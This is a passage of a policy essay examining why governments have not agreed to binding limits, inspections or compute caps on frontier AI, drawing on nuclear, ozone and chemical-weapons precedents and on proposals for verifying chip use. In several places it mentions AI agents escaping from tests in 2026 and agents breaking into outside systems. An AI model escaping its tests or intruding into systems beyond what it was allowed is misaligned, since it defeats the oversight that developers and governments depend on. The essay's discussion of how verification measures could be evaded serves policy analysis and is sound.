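Hoxtell reports that officials in the Council of Europe talks broadly resisted detailed rules on research because they feared stifling innovation, and wanted the treaty to focus on the use of AI. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues observe that lawmakers in both the United States and China appear to have retreated from ambitious regulation of large-scale AI to avoid falling behind. They quote an American legislator who worried about "ceding ground to China", and a Chinese discussion that described failing to develop as "the greatest threat to security".

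President Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe, but find it very difficult to "take aggressive action together" because they value AI for global competition. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes both Trump and Kreps.

Distrust makes the race harder to stop. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. But if the account in ChinaTalk is right, those controls were one reason Beijing did not want to talk. Sceptics also had some evidence from the conduct of Chinese companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of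 the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

Most countries, however, have no company in the race, so they would lose no lead if a treaty slowed American and Chinese developers. If this were the only explanation, we would expect some of them to have proposed a cap. They may have expected a veto, and some may also want faster progress for their own reasons. Stokel-Walker notes that countries differ in how much they gain from rapid AI development.

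### Disagreement about the danger

The plans ask governments to give up money, secrets and military options, which makes sense only if catastrophe is reasonably likely. A minister who puts the chance at one in ten thousand has good reason to refuse. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, would be if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most put the chance below 10%, but 38% put it at 10% or higher.

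If this explanation is right, new evidence of danger should lead to stronger proposals, and to some extent it did. After AI agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification". None of the summit declarations had gone that far. But the governments at Bletchley had already accepted that AI could cause catastrophic harm, and still adopted nothing binding. A government can sign a statement about potential harm while thinking the harm unlikely, so its signature is weak evidence of how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is.

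China's position is hard to read for the same reason. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave a speech that contained his first known reference to the loss of control of AI in particular, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech. She doubts that this means China's leaders share the concerns of international safety researchers, because "control" in Chinese AI policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a consultancy, sees a real change of emphasis and links it to Chinese models approaching the frontier. American and Chinese officials could sign a text that keeps AI "under human control" and mean different things by that phrase.

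Trump's dismissal of the danger is on record, but what most other governments believe is a matter of inference.

### Doubts about verification

A government might support a halt in principle and still refuse to sign one that nobody could check, because a rival could secretly continue.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement. They divide the work into three tasks: making sure monitored chips obey the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that have been hidden. They expect the first two to be technically feasible now, and the third to become impractical first as better algorithms reduce the hardware needed to break the rules. The paper does not address legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

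A registry of new chips is feasible because production is concentrated. Chip production depends on TSMC and ASML, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few plants could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. Governments have not set up such a registry, but they would not need new technology to start one.

Chips already in use are harder to locate. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten take from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only about 3 million, or 15% of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large facilities. Governments with access to sales records, electricity data and intelligence could find many more.

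Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's draft would require registering clusters more than 600 times smaller, so satellites could at best support other methods.

The simplest checks at known sites rely on people and are the closest to being ready. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. Three depend on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Governments could introduce these three with relatively little preparation, though their success would depend on how many people know about a violation and how well those people keep it secret. Data centres already use security cameras, as Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*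 (2025), but international inspectors would need access to them or, more likely, cameras of their own to check that nobody adds, removes or alters chips.

Inspectors can also confirm that a building's power is off without learning anything about the models inside. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort. It is much harder to let chips run permitted models while making sure they do not train new ones, as MIRI's draft requires.

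The technology for that is mostly at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current flowing into a chip matches the work its operator has declared. The measurements come from an Nvidia H200 on a test system. A real inspector would face tens of thousands of chips and perhaps an operator trying to deceive them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a cluster's network traffic for later checking, but offers only a schematic design.

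Another approach is to build the control into the chip. One design by the researcher James Petrie would let a chip begin a training run only with a valid digital signature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the circuit needs about 40,000 transistors for each security block, a negligible share of the 80 billion in an H100. But no prototype exists, and governments would still have to decide who signs and what happens if a signatory does not respond.

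Baker and colleagues think people could probably circumvent the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. In their summary, they don't estimate how many years this will take, but they say that funding, pilot programmes and attempts to break the systems will determine whether states have a few early options or well-tested tools when they need them. MIRI is more confident that its agreement would work immediately, partly because the agreement would let inspectors shut down any chips they could not check.

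These gaps are real, but there is little sign that they influenced the negotiations. The published drafts contain no case of a government proposing a limit on training and withdrawing it after experts said nobody could check compliance. Negotiators in Strasbourg even removed an article protecting whistleblowers, although whistleblowing is one of the most readily available ways to check compliance. They were writing a human rights treaty and may not have thought about compute caps.

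### Why incident reporting is missing too

Some useful measures need hardly any verification. For example, governments could agree that a company whose AI agents break into an outside system must tell its own government within three days, and that the government must then tell the country affected. This would require no inspectors or new chips, and it would not slow training. Some incidents would stay hidden, but an honest country would lose much less if another country hid an incident than if it trained AI in secret.

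The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but no international agreement makes such reporting mandatory worldwide. The Council of Europe convention requires its parties to exchange information about risks only "as appropriate", and the United States and China each decide what to send through the channel between them.

The difficulty of verification cannot explain this, and the race explains little of it, though reports might embarrass a company or reveal weaknesses in its systems. A belief that the danger is small explains it better, as does a reluctance to bind private companies. Hoxtell documents a cause of that reluctance that is not among the six explanations. American negotiators said they could accept duties only on the use of AI by the public sector and its contractors, because Congress had not given the executive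 the authority to regulate private AI more widely. They could have signed a treaty and asked Congress for a law afterwards, so the obstacle was political as well as legal.

### Access for developing countries

A government with few chips may see a treaty that limits chips and research as a way for the countries that already have AI to keep it from everyone else. Nighat Dad, who has advised the UN on AI, told Stokel-Walker that only a few companies and their home governments can slow AI down. A poor country may reasonably spend its limited diplomatic effort on getting trained engineers and a computing centre.

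The Group of 77's statements support this explanation, since it called capacity-building its first priority in the UN negotiations. China uses similar arguments. Its ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

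But countries that want access to AI may also support oversight. At the same meeting, Liberia's ambassador said the Council should not wait for a collapse before building collective defences, though he also warned against overregulation. Kenya and South Africa joined China's new AI organization in July, and two months later their presidents signed the call for an institution that could enable verification. Developing countries' priorities also cannot explain the gaps in the Council of Europe convention, because the European Commission and the United States dominated those talks.

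### What China has proposed

China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative emphasized respect for national sovereignty and a central role for the UN. A 13-point action plan followed at the World AI Conference in 2025, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026). At the same 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

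Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, among them Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members by early August, nearly all from Asia, Africa and Latin America. WAICO will train people, match countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and support the UN's work. China also offered developing countries 5,000 training places at the conference where it launched WAICO, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026).

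WAICO has no inspectors. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, went through the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI, and WAICO's functions include coordinating rules and technical standards, encouraging open-source AI and sharing good practice. A Council of all the members decides by consensus, or by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach one. A member can leave on a year's notice. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might eventually produce binding rules, but he does not list inspection among its functions, and published accounts of China's earlier proposals do not mention it either.

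The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China was the first to ratify, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) counts 38 founding members and says the organization was still preparing to operate fully.

Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance and to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. If she is right, WAICO would be an awkward starting point for an inspectorate, because its members would have to inspect the country that supplies them. But it shows that China can quickly gather dozens of governments behind an institution that offers them something they want.

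### The limits of the forum

Diplomats can negotiate only what their mandate allows. The Council of Europe's Statute excludes national defence, so its drafting committee could hardly have written rules for armies. Governments usually seek consensus on UN resolutions on AI, which lets the most reluctant among them weaken the text. In any case, the General Assembly cannot order a state to admit inspectors.

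These limits were probably not the main cause, because if they were, states would have proposed the powers in forums without them. The AI summits had no statute and could discuss anything, but their published texts provide for no international inspectors or binding caps. The talks on autonomous weapons do cover armed forces, but governments there have not agreed that the result should be binding.

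The UN's preference for consensus is also more a habit than a rule. The Assembly appointed its scientific panel by a vote, over American objections. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the Group of 77, told Stokel-Walker that member states can introduce resolutions at any time. A resolution asking for international inspections would not be binding, but it would formally propose that power. Magliveras wrote in August 2026 that nobody at the UN was discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

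Hoxtell writes that Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries cared more about attracting many members to the Council of Europe convention than about writing an ambitious text. They would probably have the same priority in any other forum.

| Explanation | What documents show | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| National security and sovereignty | EU governments kept national security out of the Council of Europe talks | That states would refuse inspectors at civilian sites for the same reason |
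| Fear of losing a race | Officials resisted rules on research; American and Chinese politicians cited competition | That either country would accept limits if the other did |
| Disagreement about the danger | Trump denies the danger; researchers' estimates vary widely | What most governments privately believe |
| Doubts about verification | Several methods are untested or exist only as designs | That this influenced any negotiation |
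| Developing countries' priorities | The Group of 77 put capacity first; WAICO's members want access | That these countries would oppose inspections |
| Limits of the forum | The Council of Europe's Statute excludes defence; the UN resolution excludes military AI | That states would grant the powers somewhere else |

Of the possible reasons states refused to limit AI development, the race to develop it has the best support. Security and the rules of the negotiating forums explain the military exemptions. States also left out measures that would have demanded little of them, which suggests that they were not very concerned and were reluctant to regulate companies.

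### The case against a global authority

Governments might also be right to withhold these powers. An authority that could find and switch off every large cluster would have enormous influence over the world economy and military power. Its leaders could use a safety rule to hold back a rival, or pass on trade secrets that inspectors had seen. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would decide what every other member may build.

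Baker and colleagues favour more research on verification but warn that verification could concentrate information and power. They suggest limiting it to very large amounts of computation, using technology that keeps models and data secret, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. MIRI acknowledges some risk of authoritarianism but considers it smaller than the risk on the present course, in which a single company or government might control superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon without a halt. If it is a century away, the authority would create a risk of authoritarianism now to prevent a danger that may never come.

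A temporary restriction could also become permanent. Officials who lifted it too early might be responsible for a catastrophe, but nobody would blame them for keeping it another year. The restrictions would probably also become more intrusive, because better algorithms would force the authority to monitor smaller clusters and more people. Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to cost more as a result. The authority might start by monitoring a few hundred data centres and eventually extend this to university laboratories and small businesses.

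Advocates reply that people can reverse a halt that turns out to be unnecessary but cannot reverse extinction. The draft also includes regular reviews and lets the Council raise the caps. However, if the authority became a tyranny, that might be irreversible too.

States would also lose benefits by halting AI development. MIRI accepts that its agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the United States' technological lead. People could keep using existing models, and specialized AI for medicine or climate research could continue. But a general-purpose model can help both chemists and engineers, and exempting particular applications would not replace that broad usefulness. If stronger general models would speed up the search for a cancer treatment by ten years, a long halt would lead to many deaths.

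MIRI argues that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry. Someone could agree with that and still oppose the authority. Suppose a halt lowered the chance of extinction from 10% to 5% but added a 6% chance of permanent worldwide tyranny. Anyone who thought the two outcomes equally bad should then reject the halt. These numbers are invented, and MIRI would put the chance of tyranny much lower, but no one can reliably measure either risk.

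## Whether the existing instruments could acquire the missing powers

Treaties can gain powers that their first members refused to grant. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but its inspectors had few practical ways to look for hidden nuclear sites until the 1990s. The AI instruments are only a few years old, so they could still change a great deal.

Some people hope the existing instruments will not acquire the missing powers. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), for example, reject limits of this kind outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Those who want stronger powers disagree about whether to add them to the existing instruments.

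### Three views of the existing instruments

Some writers see the existing instruments as first steps. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describe the UN panel and dialogue as "concrete governance architecture" and want the next Secretary-General to build on the panel's report. They work at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which proposed an international AI panel to the UN's advisers before the UN created one. A commentator on Singapore Law Watch concedes that the UN is slow but values the dialogue because every country has a seat, including countries that did not build AI but whose schools and labour markets it will change.

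The UN's work on AI is growing. At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, Guterres announced a child safety pledge, a network for training, a global fund and an initiative on AI's environmental effects, but none of these brings the UN closer to inspecting a data centre. Hickok and colleagues also point to a 2021 report by the UN human rights office, which recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. Five years later, no binding UN instrument contains such a ban.

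Others suspect that weak instruments substitute for stronger ones, because they let governments appear to act and so relieve the pressure to do more. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov calls such bodies "empty institutions". One of his examples is the UN Forum on Forests, which governments set up in 2000 after years of failing to agree on a forest treaty. Amba Kak comes close to this view when she criticizes the New Delhi declaration as generic voluntary promises. Aguirre is milder and welcomes the leaders' calls of September 2026, but argues that the situation is too urgent for calls without practical solutions.

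The United States voted against the UN panel's members and called the panel an overreach, which is some evidence against the suspicious view. It would be unlikely to have done so if it found the panel a convenient substitute for real controls. The view fits the summits better, since the United States signed the New Delhi text while rejecting global governance.

MIRI thinks authority over AI would have to start instead with an agreement between the United States and China that other countries join later. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI also opposes a gradual approach. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence now rather than wait for "another warning shot".

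Others would begin with a coalition that leaves China out. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that democracies secure a lead in AI and then offer other countries a share of the benefits for joining them. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) responds to a later essay, in which Amodei proposes that governments have the power to block or withdraw models that outside testers find too dangerous. A group of democracies could adopt that power among themselves, but they would still have no authority over Chinese developers.

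### The Baruch Plan, 1946

States have previously faced this choice between starting small and asking for full authority. In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to a new UN commission on atomic energy. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for violations. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the authority was working.

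The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones, and he refused to give up the veto. Ten of the commission's twelve members approved the American approach in December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union vetoed it in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb the following year.

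Stalin might have refused even a modest plan, since he had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945. On that reading, the obstacle was the Soviet Union's determination to catch up, which a slower start would not have removed. The plan's failure is nonetheless often taken as a warning against asking for everything at once.

AI presents a similar problem, because the country in second place may see a halt as a way to keep it there. The United States has about five times China's share of the computing capacity in the largest AI clusters, and a cap on new training would leave that gap in place. But nobody has built superintelligence yet, so MIRI's draft would bind both countries before either has it, whereas in 1946 the Soviet Union had to trust a rival that already had the atomic bomb.

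### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq, 1991

Today's nuclear inspections developed more gradually. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. For two decades, inspectors mostly checked what each country had declared.

Iraq exposed the weakness of this arrangement. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to admit inspectors, who uncovered a secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, which the IAEA was already inspecting regularly. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency could demand access to undeclared sites, and in 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples.

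This is good evidence that an institution can acquire stronger powers after a shock, but also that the change can be slow and incomplete. The protocol came six years after the discovery, and it binds only the countries that accept it. In 1993, North Korea refused the agency's demand for access to two sites. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

An AI inspectorate would face the same kind of cheating, since a country could show inspectors its legal clusters and train a banned model elsewhere. However, a training run leaves nothing comparable to the particles from uranium enrichment, which an inspector can pick up with a cotton swab. The IAEA also started with binding promises and a staff of inspectors. None of the AI instruments has either, so governments would have much less to strengthen after a shock.

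The nuclear model still appeals to at least one candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general, who called for AI regulation similar to that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

### The ozone treaties, 1985 and 1987

The ozone agreements are the best precedent for supporters of first steps. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which states adopted in March 1985, did not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting gases, called CFCs, by the end of the century. They did so before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic hole.

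The protocol also contained three of the powers that the AI plans require. It capped production, and it restricted trade with non-members, which gave them a reason to join. If consensus failed, a large enough majority of members could tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, binding even those who voted against. A fund agreed in 1990 helped poorer countries pay for the transition, and China and India joined soon afterwards.

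Some of this would carry over to AI. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, just as a few make advanced chips. The Group of 77's priorities also suggest that money and computing capacity could win support from developing countries.

The differences are large, though. Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals and go on selling refrigerators. The leading countries have no such replacement for the military and economic advantage they hope to gain from general-purpose AI. Ozone loss was also reversible, and scientists could measure it as it happened, whereas MIRI fears a danger that might not be clearly measurable until it was too late.

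Even so, the ozone precedent counters a common objection to starting talks, that the technical details are unsettled. The ozone negotiators did not know in 1985 which cuts they would adopt in 1987. In *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a 2026 post, David Manheim argues that such unsettled details are no obstacle to negotiating a treaty. However, he expects that drafts such as MIRI's "won't go anywhere" and will not determine what a real treaty contains.

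### Chemical and biological weapons

MIRI's challenge inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993. Negotiators had discussed a ban for decades. Iraq's use of poison gas in the 1980s, including the 1988 attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja, made a ban urgent, and the end of the Cold War made agreement possible.

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host cannot legally refuse, and the treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within twelve hours. But no member requested one in the convention's first 28 years. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence sources or face a demand in return, and it is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. A 1998 American law also allows the president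 to refuse an inspection on national security grounds, despite the treaty. Inspections under MIRI's proposal would be easier to block because the United States and China would each have a veto.

The rest of the convention has worked much better. Inspectors routinely visit declared sites, and by 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. The organization has also gained a new power. In November 2017 Russia used its veto to end a UN investigation that identified who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The following June, the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to let their own inspectors do that work, despite Russian opposition. They did not need to amend the treaty, because it already bound them to a ban and gave them a staff of experts and a voting rule under which no single state could block a decision.

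The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but provides no routine way to check compliance. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. Governments spent the second half of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to add inspections. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, arguing that inspections would endanger company secrets and defensive research without catching cheats, and the talks collapsed.

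The exposure of a secret programme led to stronger inspections for nuclear weapons but not for biological ones. One likely reason is that the United States could support tougher nuclear rules with little effect on its own facilities, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear powers to accept the inspections it imposes on other members, whereas the biological protocol would have sent inspectors to American laboratories.

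An AI agreement would resemble the biological protocol in this respect, because the most important sites belong to the United States and China. Limits on AI research would be about as hard to check as limits on germ research, since small teams can do either. But large training runs, at least while they need thousands of chips, are easier to find than small biological laboratories.

### Legal routes and where one state can block them

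Even if governments wanted stronger powers, they would need a legal way to create them. The table lists the main routes and the point at which a single state could block each one.

| Route | What it could create | Where one state can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the Council of Europe convention | New duties for all parties, except on national defence | Any party can decline the amendment, which then binds nobody |
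| Adding a protocol to the convention | New duties for states that ratify it | Ratification: a state that declines stays free |
| Reviewing the UN panel and dialogue | A wider mandate or a permanent forum for talks | The search for consensus; after a vote, access to its own sites |
| A Security Council decision | Binding orders to every UN member | The vote, if the state is a permanent member |
| A new treaty | All eight powers | Consensus in the talks, where required; ratification |

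A protocol is the more realistic way to extend the Council of Europe convention. Willing states could, for example, agree that the convention's duties apply while a company is still training a model. But the convention has to enter into force first. Membership is another obstacle. China's absence matters more than that of any country except the United States, and because China took no part in drafting the convention, it can join only if every existing party consents to inviting it.

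In theory, the UN bodies are easier to change. Tony Oweke told Stokel-Walker that 2027 or 2028 is the only time governments can review both the panel and the dialogue and "potentially give it more teeth". He was referring to work on norms and principles. The General Assembly could go further, for example by letting the panel recommend policy or reviving the permanent Plenary on AI that negotiators removed in 2025. Oweke thinks any greater role depends on persuading the US government to value the UN, which he calls "an extremely uphill task".

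No country has a veto in the Assembly, so a majority could also start treaty talks over American objections. The treaty banning nuclear test explosions shows what might follow. India blocked the text in the Geneva disarmament conference in August 1996, and supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3 a few weeks later. But the treaty takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, and after 30 years it is still not in force. In 2017, 122 countries avoided this problem by adopting a complete ban on nuclear weapons that needed only 50 ratifications. It entered into force in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members.

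The Security Council could act fastest. In 2004, after the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's network that sold nuclear technology, it passed Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every state to register large AI clusters and report serious incidents. The United States and China can each veto resolutions, so the Council is a poor place to begin controlling either of them. But if the two had already agreed on limits, they could use the Council to impose them on every other state, as long as Britain, France and Russia did not veto this.

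A new treaty could contain whatever its members wanted. An article on the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, compares four designs for an AI organization and prefers one run by governments, with experts and civil society taking part. For the United States, the hardest step would be Senate approval after the signing, because the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can defeat a treaty. A president can make some agreements without that vote, but a later president can usually leave them just as easily.

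### MIRI's staged path

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt its whole draft at once. In MIRI's account of how they might reach it, the United States and China begin with things they can do while still distrusting each other:

1. They jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each starts tracking chips and research at home, and they share limited information and begin work on verification.
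2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, disclose information about their most consequential AI systems and tell each other in advance about major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits that each can verify, test the methods together and turn the result into a binding agreement. Other countries then join, and members try to persuade those that remain outside.

The incident channel of September 2026 fits the second stage, though it does not provide for advance notice of training runs. The guardrails reported from Shenzhen might include a promise like the one in the first stage, but their content is unclear. The two governments have announced no plan to reach the third stage.

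Nuclear history gives this path some support. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their ground-based missiles of intermediate range, under which each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. MIRI cites this treaty as a model for monitoring chip factories. In 1988 the two countries also agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range missiles. They did all this without a world authority and without waiting for other countries.

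But each country could see the other's missile launches on radar, so neither had to rely on the notices alone. The 1987 treaty removed a class of missiles that both governments had decided they could do without, whereas an AI cap would restrict the systems that both countries value most. The treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

A joint promise may also be weaker than it looks. MacCarthy and Schonander explain that when Biden and Xi affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy wise, and they negotiated only when and where to announce it. Such statements are easy to make because they need no verification. But each government would accept a halt only if the other did too, so announcing shared views does little to prepare them to negotiate one.

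Some observers think the United States and China are closer on AI than their rivalry suggests. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both governments in 2026 to use their September dialogue to explore slowing frontier AI development, starting with a way to define urgent safety concerns.

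Other countries are less certain to follow. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, and most countries eventually joined. India, Pakistan and Israel did not, and all three built nuclear weapons. The treaty still greatly limited the number of nuclear powers. On MIRI's view of superintelligence, a single holdout with enough chips could undo the agreement, so its draft backs its invitation to join with sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

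MIRI relies on events to make governments willing, such as a near miss, a wave of public support or a better understanding of the danger among officials. The summer's escaped agents were a near miss of a kind, and they led to a leaders' appeal and an incident channel within about two months. New powers took two to six years to arrive in the ozone and Iraqi cases, so the response to the escapes may not be finished, but AI could change a great deal in six years.

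### Proposals from lawyers and former officials

Several people with experience of international law and disarmament published their own answers in the autumn of 2026. One of the first was *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026), which Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, wrote with Beatrice Walton. They argue that the company heads' warnings require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. This supports making new law but does not create any of the eight powers. Both a treaty requiring companies to report incidents and MIRI's treaty would satisfy their argument.

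Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland and UN human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the organization that enforces the chemical weapons ban, look to existing regimes in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They point out that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. These two examples would lead to quite different institutions. An AI body modelled on nuclear safeguards would have the third power, inspection.

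A body modelled on disease control would mainly receive reports. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, governments rewrote the international health rules so that a country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a potential international emergency. The organization cannot enter a country without permission, and its team investigating the origins of COVID-19 did not reach Wuhan until January 2021, a year after the outbreak became known. An AI version would warn governments earlier about escaped agents, but it would provide none of the eight powers.

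Craig Martin and Michael Kelly, two law professors in the United States, make the most direct case for limits. They argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. In their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

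Binding constraints on development would create at least part of the first power, and independent audits would create part of the third. How much of each power they would create depends on who does the auditing. If American auditors checked American companies and Chinese auditors checked Chinese ones, the arrangement would be easier to accept because neither government would have to admit foreign inspectors, but each would have to trust the other's auditors. Audits by an international body or the rival country would be more convincing, but both governments would have to admit foreign inspectors, which the United States rejected for its biological laboratories in 2001.
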